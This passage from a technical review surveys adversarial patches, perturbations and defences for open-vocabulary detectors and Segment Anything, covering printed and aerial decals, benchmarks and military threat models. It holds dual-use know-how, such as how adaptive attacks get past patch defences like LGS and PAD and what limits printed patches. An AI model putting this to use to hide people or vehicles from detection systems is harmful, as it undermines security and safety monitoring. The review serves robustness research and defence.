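| Altered frames | No attack: without → with filter | After the attack: without → with filter | Loss to the attack: without → with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.45 → 31.44 | 43.45 → 28.90 | 4.00 → 2.54 |
| 7 | 48.26 → 31.41 | 42.95 → 30.86 | 5.31 → 0.55 |
| 14 | 53.94 → 38.32 | 43.58 → 37.21 | 10.36 → 1.11 |

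The filtered model scored lower than the unfiltered one in all six conditions, even after an attack. The last column makes the filter look more effective than it was, because the loss nearly disappears in the longer attacks. An object that moves quickly or comes out from behind another will often fail the overlap rule even in an unaltered video.

Another simple defence is to distort the image, which is meant to break up the perturbation. For SAM 2, which had no dedicated defence at the time, Zhou and colleagues added simulated splashes or changed the colour saturation at five levels of severity. Accuracy on clean DAVIS videos kept falling as the distortion grew, while accuracy under their attack barely changed. In their later AdvPCS paper, they repeated the test on SAM 3 and SAM 3.1 with images from SA-Co. The mIoU on clean images fell from about 70% to 40%, while the mIoU under attack stayed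 below 15% throughout.

These two distortions imitate bad conditions, so a filter designed to remove noise, such as a network that reconstructs the clean image, might still work. But an adaptive attacker could optimise through such a filter too, as Croce and Hein did with cropping.

Pruning deletes some of a model's weights, which might remove the ones that an attack relies on. It failed in both papers, even though they used fixed perturbations, which are easier to defend against than ones adapted to the pruned model. On SAM 2, deleting 40% of the weights clearly harmed accuracy on clean videos without restoring it on attacked ones. On SAM 3 and SAM 3.1, deleting 60% cut clean mIoU from about 70% to below 5%, while mIoU under attack stayed near zero.

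### Finding the patch and covering it

Unlike a faint change to the whole image, a patch gives the defender something to look for. Zheng and colleagues compared eleven patch defences on eleven detectors, using 94 kinds of patch and 94,000 images. All the detectors have fixed label sets. Against patches that hide people, average AP for "person" was 30.74 without a defence. These are the results for some of the defences:

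| Defence | How it works | Mean AP |
|---|---|---|
| NutNet | flags areas that a generative model of clean images does not fit | 76.53 |
| PAD | uses SAM to outline suspicious regions | 76.12 |
| NAPGuard | runs a detector trained to find patches | 75.94 |
| LGS | smooths areas where neighbouring pixels differ sharply | 71.58 |
| SAC | runs a segmentation network trained to outline patches | 60.88 |

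PAD takes about 30 seconds per image, which is too slow for a car or a security camera. NutNet is among the fastest of the eleven defences.

NAPGuard located patches most accurately, but attacks succeeded least often against NutNet, so better patch detection did not mean better protection for the detector. *Don't Lag, RAG* (Kazoom, Lapid and colleagues, 2025) gives a large vision-language model an image together with similar examples from a database of known patches. Without any training for the task, one openly available model recognised attacked images with 95% accuracy and Google's Gemini 2.0 with 98%. This can warn a system not to trust an image, but it doesn't help the detector find a person the patch has hidden.

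Adaptive attacks bypassed SAC easily. An attacker can defeat LGS by adding a penalty for sharp differences between pixels when making the patch, and Liang and colleagues already used a mild version of this penalty for their Grounding DINO patches. PAD resisted adaptive attacks well, which Zheng and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of computing useful gradients through SAM and the steps around it. This protection is weak, since an attacker can compute gradients using a smoother approximation of a difficult step, and many attacks on SAM itself use its gradients without trouble. Zmask and Jedi detect properties that patches seem to need to work, such as unusually strong activations inside the detector, and patches without those properties were less effective.

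Patches that look like natural pictures are harder for defences to find, and against one such type most defences improved AP by less than ten points. These patches are also less harmful, leaving AP at 73.48 with no defence, compared with 33.89 for a classic printed patch. Zheng and colleagues found that varied training data helps most. Retraining SAC on their own patch collection raised its AP from 4.17 to 71.29 against a type of patch not in the collection. Another defence, Adyolo, improved only from 18.29 to 22.36 on the same patches.

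Most of these defences change the image before the detector processes it, so they could be placed in front of Grounding DINO or YOLO-World without altering the model, whatever words the user types. The grey-square control used by Liang and colleagues shows that a defence that found every patch and painted it grey would undo every failure in that benchmark. How much a real defence would recover depends on whether it recognises patches made for open-vocabulary detectors, and none of the 94 kinds of patch was made for them.

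Small and distant objects are probably the hardest to defend, because patches on them cover few pixels, and Zheng and colleagues found that the defences locate small patches less well. Nguyen and colleagues list defending small objects as an open problem for detectors in general, along with protecting against attacks that combine text and images.

### Defences with a guarantee

A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack of a stated kind can succeed within set limits, even if the attacker adapts to the defence. For patch attacks, the limits are usually the number and size of the patches.

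DetectorGuard pairs an ordinary detector with a robust classifier that estimates where objects are. If the classifier finds an object that none of the detector's boxes accounts for, the system raises an alarm. According to *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025), this lowers accuracy on clean images from VOC, COCO and KITTI by less than 1%. ObjectSeeker draws lines across the image, blacks out everything on one side of each line, and runs the detector on every masked copy. Some copies will contain no part of an adversarial patch, so the patch can't affect what the detector finds in them.

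The certified defences DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker did worse than the best uncertified defences in the test by Zheng and colleagues. With one patch in the picture, YOLOv3 had an AP of 32.20 undefended, 68.50 with DetectorGuard, 69.16 with ObjectSeeker and 87.42 with the uncertified NutNet. The test used a fixed attack, so it did not measure the benefit of certification.

ObjectSeeker's guarantee is weakest for a patch that someone wears. The person in the earlier example is 100 pixels wide and 300 high. If they wear a 50-pixel patch in the middle, any mask that hides the patch from one side leaves at most the top or bottom 125 pixels of the person visible. A box around that part has an IoU of 0.42 with the true box, which is too low to count as a detection. *AdROD* also reports that ObjectSeeker is less effective when the patch overlaps the object.

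The idea should carry over to open-vocabulary detectors, because a masked copy without the patch is safe whatever phrase the user types. It would take considerable computation, though. With 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines and two sides to each, the detector has to process 120 masked copies of every image, and handling a second patch multiplies that number again. The proof also doesn't cover a faint change spread over the whole picture, because neither side of any line would be clean.

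## Do the results hold for real cameras and military use?

Researchers have printed and photographed patches designed to fool closed-set detectors, with mixed results. None of the printed-patch studies described below targeted an open-vocabulary detector or Segment Anything, so the evidence for a physical threat to those models comes from digital tests and from results on older detectors.

### From image file to photograph

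The strongest attacks need access to the image file. An attacker who can change only the physical scene has to use something like a patch or a sticker. Researchers test these in two ways.

In a simulated test, researchers paste a patch into photographs or render it in a 3D scene. The patch benchmark by Liang and colleagues and the test in which stickers misled a household robot were both simulated.

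In a physical test, researchers print the patch, put it in front of a camera and run the model on the new photographs. The patch has to work despite printing, camera noise, and changes in distance, viewpoint and light. *AdvScene* (2026) proposes a test between digital and physical, which puts one fixed patch into a digital reconstruction of a real place and varies how it appears on camera.

The only test of printed patterns against open-vocabulary detectors is limited to the adversarial shirts in some of the benchmark's photographs. Grounding DINO and YOLO-World detected all 41 test wearers, but the shirts were designed to fool older detectors.

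### What printing costs an attack

Biton, Shams and colleagues (2025), in *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World*, measured the loss on five objects: a car, a stop sign, a bottle, a cup and a potted plant. They made patches against two closed-set detectors and pasted them into photographs, then printed the same patches as stickers on an industrial printer and photographed the objects again. The table gives each detector's average confidence in the five objects.

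| Detector | No patch | Patch pasted into the file | Same patch printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 0.96 | 0.55 | 0.88 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.93 |

Printing removed about four fifths of the patches' effect on YOLOv3 and three quarters of their effect on Faster R-CNN. At a threshold of 0.5, the pasted patches hid the cup and the plant from YOLOv3, while the printed ones hid nothing. The plant scored slightly higher with a printed patch than with none. Faster R-CNN found all five objects even with the pasted patches, so the attacks were weak before printing, and a stronger patch might keep more of its effect when printed.

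Biton and colleagues blame the printer's colours and camera noise. The photographed stickers differed from the digital patches in 99.3% of pixels, but two photographs of an unchanged scene taken 30 seconds apart also differed in 78.3%. The size of the difference is better evidence, since the largest change to any pixel value averaged 221 levels for the stickers and 75 for the repeated photographs.

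The gap can be closed in some conditions. Biton and colleagues also projected a pattern onto the object and adjusted it using the camera's own pictures, so the optimisation accounted for colour and noise. They report success in the laboratory and, outdoors, against a parked car and a stop sign. The method needs a stationary target, a clear line of sight and a suitable surface, which rules out most moving people and vehicles.

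A loss of this size would matter for Grounding DINO, because the digital patches often left a person's score only a little below the threshold. For example, if a person scored 0.7 without a patch and 0.2 with a digital one, and printing removed four fifths of that drop, the person would score 0.6, far above the usual threshold of 0.3. Nobody has measured whether printing would weaken these patches that much.

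### Printed patches that still worked

Two papers from April 2026, which share three authors, report printed patches that kept working. In Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026), *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, volunteers wore a patch 24 centimetres square in offices and corridors, and the detector stopped finding them. The researchers also photographed a wearer from 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres, facing the camera and turned 30 degrees to either side, with 20 trials for each combination. They report high success rates, particularly at 1 to 1.5 metres and when the wearer faced the camera.

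Yan and colleagues describe 1.5 metres as far range for surveillance, but many street cameras are much farther from the people they film. At 15 metres, the patch would cover a hundredth of the image area it covers at 1.5 metres, so the camera would lose much of the patch's fine detail.

Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, optimised one patch against YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN together. When pasted into COCO images, the patch lowered the average mAP of three detectors to 28.3, compared with 54.2 for a plain grey patch. The paper shows the printed patch only in example pictures of cars outdoors and people indoors. It describes the physical success rates as consistently high but gives no figures, and a few pictures can't show how often the patch fails.

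These results make it plausible that a printed patch can hide a nearby person or car from a closed-set detector. The two papers tested versions of YOLO, SSD and Faster R-CNN, none of which takes text input.

### Vehicles seen from the air

A camera overhead records less of a patch. If a patch has *R* printed dots along a side of *s* metres, and each image pixel covers *g* metres of ground, then the number of dots that fall within the width of one pixel is

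ρ = *R* · *g* / *s*

For a 2-metre roof decal with 256 dots along each side and pixels that cover 5.6 centimetres, ρ is about 7.2, so the camera averages about seven dots in each direction into one pixel. Any pattern finer than that disappears. Doubling the camera's height doubles *g* and therefore ρ.

Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, found that strips laid around a car worked better than a patch on its roof in digital tests, but worse in physical ones. They used a YOLOv3 detector trained on overhead images. In the digital test, the strips lowered the detector's confidence by 85.5% and the roof patch by 72.6%. In videos taken from about 40 metres up, the printed roof patch left 20% to 34% of the original confidence, while the printed strips left 43% for one car and 75% for another. The strips work only if they lie in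 the right position relative to the car, whereas a roof patch moves with it.

In drone videos shot at about 60 metres, the detector kept between 21% and 75% of its confidence when a car carried the roof patch, depending on the car and the light. The test used only three cars and had no plain printed sheet for comparison. That comparison matters because much of the loss in the digital test came from covering the roof at all. A patch of random colours lowered mAP from 56.2 to 20.0, and the optimised patch lowered it to 6.0. The paper's table of printed results cites a 2022 study by Du and colleagues, so the measurements may come from that study.

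*Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports an earlier desert test that found printed patches "entirely ineffective" against four versions of Faster R-CNN. The team drove a Jeep around a property in California while a drone filmed it, mostly from 400 feet (about 120 metres). Sun glare, dust and trees hid or distorted both the Jeep and the patches. The attack was also harder because the scenes differed from the pictures used to make the patches. Hartnett and colleagues caution that they did not explore conditions systematically and judged some results by eye.

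In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) tested one open-vocabulary model, CLIPSeg, and only in simulation. CLIPSeg marks the pixels that match a given phrase. The researchers optimised roof decals against two closed-set models, then tried them on CLIPSeg without using its weights. One set of decals could use colours spread evenly over the range a screen can show, and the other could use only colours measured from the researchers' own printer.

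The table gives the percentage of vehicles that CLIPSeg outlined correctly without a decal but missed with one. The figures for optimised decals are averages of three runs.

| Phrase | Ordinary decal | Optimised, screen colours | Optimised, printer's colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a car" | 32.6 | 55.3 | 43.4 |
| "a parked car" | 37.0 | 53.6 | 41.4 |

An ordinary decal of the same size already caused most of the failures. Limiting the colours to those the printer could produce removed more than half of the extra failures caused by optimisation. However, the printer's colours made the attack stronger on three of the six closed-set segmentation models.

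A third phrase, "a vehicle seen from above", gave no result because CLIPSeg did not outline any vehicle correctly with it, even without a decal. In this test, the phrase did more harm than any decal, and a user could easily have chosen it because it describes the pictures accurately.

Shrestha and colleagues also printed a decal, put it on two die-cast model cars and photographed them from scaled-down heights. RetinaNet, a closed-set detector, found the car in all 21 decal pictures that matched the simulated range of heights. With no successes in *n* independent trials, the highest success rate that is still plausible at the 95% level is

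*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 21 trials, the upper limit is 13.3%. The simulated rate from almost directly overhead was 12.1%, which is below this limit, so the experiment can't show that printing weakened the attack. The 21 pictures also came from only seven camera positions. If each position counts as one trial, the upper limit rises to about 35%.

In the full simulation, RetinaNet missed 5.1% of vehicles with the optimised decal and 3.4% with the ordinary one, so optimising the decal had little effect even before printing. The only success with a printed decal came at the closest distance, which was below the simulated range. That fits the simulated results for SegFormer, a segmentation model whose weights the attacker had. Attack success against SegFormer fell from 69.1% at 19 to 30 metres to 3.6% at 50 to 63 metres.

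### What noise and blur cost without an attacker

Poor image quality alone can greatly reduce the accuracy of open-vocabulary detectors. In *Evaluating the Performance of Open-Vocabulary Object Detection in Low-quality Image* (December 2025), Wu altered the 5,000 COCO validation images in four ways, at five strengths each. The table gives mAP for random noise with a standard deviation of 10 or 50 brightness levels, and for blur that averages squares of 4 × 4 or 12 × 12 pixels.

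| Detector | Original | Noise 10 | Noise 50 | Blur 4 | Blur 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OWL-ViT (B/16) | 24.9 | 23.3 | 9.0 | 19.0 | 9.4 |
| OWLv2 (B/16) | 31.2 | 35.3 | 19.9 | 33.9 | 22.5 |
| OWLv2 (L/14) | 34.3 | 35.7 | 28.2 | 35.2 | 26.0 |
| Grounding DINO Tiny | 31.3 | 29.9 | 18.1 | 28.7 | 15.1 |
| Detic | 22.8 | 21.4 | 8.5 | 19.8 | 8.7 |

The strongest noise cut Grounding DINO's score by 42%, and the strongest blur cut it by 52%. The heaviest JPEG compression left every detector with a score below 9. Darkening the images did much less harm, lowering Grounding DINO's score only to 28.5. Both OWLv2 models scored higher with slight noise or blur than on the original images. This is hard to explain unless Wu measured the originals differently, so the small losses in the table are unreliable.

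Random noise with a standard deviation of 10 levels lowered Grounding DINO's score by about 4%, while an optimised change of at most 8 levels lowered a large closed-set DINO's score by 87% when the attacker had its weights. An attacker who can edit the image file therefore does far more damage than a poor camera would at the same visibility. The loss from a printed patch, however, may be no greater than that from bad weather or a long lens.

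*Robust Onion* (Pathak, Karuppasamy and colleagues, 2026) tested six open-vocabulary detectors on images with simulated motion blur, air turbulence or pixelation, the last made by shrinking each image and enlarging it again. On pixelated COCO images, Grounding DINO Tiny's score fell from 48.5 to 29.3, a small GLIP's from 46.6 to 26.2, and a large YOLO-World's from 45.4 to 10.1. YOLO-World had best resisted the patches of Liang and colleagues, so a detector that resists patches can still do badly on poor-quality images.

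Pathak and colleagues found that the image encoder largely determines how much accuracy a detector loses. Detectors with similar encoders lost similar amounts, even when their other parts and training data differed. The detectors lost the least accuracy on large objects that were alone in the picture and the most on small and crowded objects, which are common in drone footage.

Pathak and colleagues had a language model rewrite captions to mention the low resolution, and GLIP did about as well with them as with the originals. Replacing specific names with broader ones also changed the detector's robustness little on average. Rewording a prompt seems unable to restore information the image has lost, which limits how much a defender can expect from free-text prompts.

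Real scenes also lower detection scores. In *Investigating Robustness of Open-Vocabulary Foundation Object Detectors under Distribution Shifts*, Chhipa, De and colleagues (2024) found that Grounding DINO's score fell from 48.4 on ordinary COCO images to 33.7 on bad-weather images, while YOLO-World's fell only from 39.3 to 37.9. In the tests by Pathak and colleagues, the small GLIP model scored 20.4 on drone images.

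Retraining an open-vocabulary detector for one camera can improve its results there, but may leave it unable to recognise much else. When Pathak and colleagues retrained all of GLIP on driving images, its score on such images rose from 31.4 to 66.4, but its score on COCO fell from 46.6 to 3.0. Adding a few small trainable parts to the frozen model gave 55.2 on driving images and 33.4 on COCO.

### Who could interfere with a military system

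None of the studies above documents an armed force using an open-vocabulary detector or Segment Anything, and none is an official test of such a model against deception. Official tests may exist, but armed forces have reason to keep them secret.

The desert test is the closest to a military one. Hartnett and most of the other researchers worked at RAND, a US policy research organisation. One of their detectors was trained on drone photographs of a Humvee, a US military vehicle, and another on satellite images assembled by a Pentagon innovation unit and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. All four detectors had fixed label sets, as did those in the TrojAI scanner tests, which covered only backdoors.

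The threat depends on what an opponent can reach. The table sets out plausible uses, without implying that any armed force has adopted them.

| Use | Who could alter the scene | Who could alter the image file | Who could alter the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone searching for vehicles | the people hiding the vehicles | an intruder in the video link or storage | the contractor who adapts it, or the publisher of the weights |
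| Analyst searching pictures posted online | the people at the site | whoever posts the picture | the same |
| Camera guarding a base | anyone who approaches | an intruder in the camera network | the installer or software supplier |
| Segment Anything outlining objects to make training data | usually nobody who knows of the project | whoever contributes pictures | the publisher of the downloaded copy |

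People hiding vehicles can change only the scene, and the evidence that attacks work is weakest for such physical changes. An intruder who can change the image file could use the much stronger digital attacks, but Hartnett and colleagues point out that someone with such access to a computer network could probably do more harm in other ways. They make an exception for images that one service collects and another processes, since an attacker could alter them in transit. Someone who posts pictures online doesn't need to break in, because they already control the files.

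A buyer who trusts a contractor's tuned detector is exposed to a backdoor even if its cameras and network are secure.

Hartnett and colleagues also argue that a patch is interesting only if it works better than simpler tricks. A sheet over a stop sign hides it from a detector too, although a person would notice. For a vehicle, the fair comparison is with ordinary camouflage netting and a plain printed sheet of the same size. In a useful public test of an open-vocabulary detector, testers would film the same vehicle uncovered, under netting, with the plain sheet and with the patch, from several heights. They would also search each video with several phrases an operator might type, because the results for CLIPSeg suggest that the choice of phrase could matter more than the patch.
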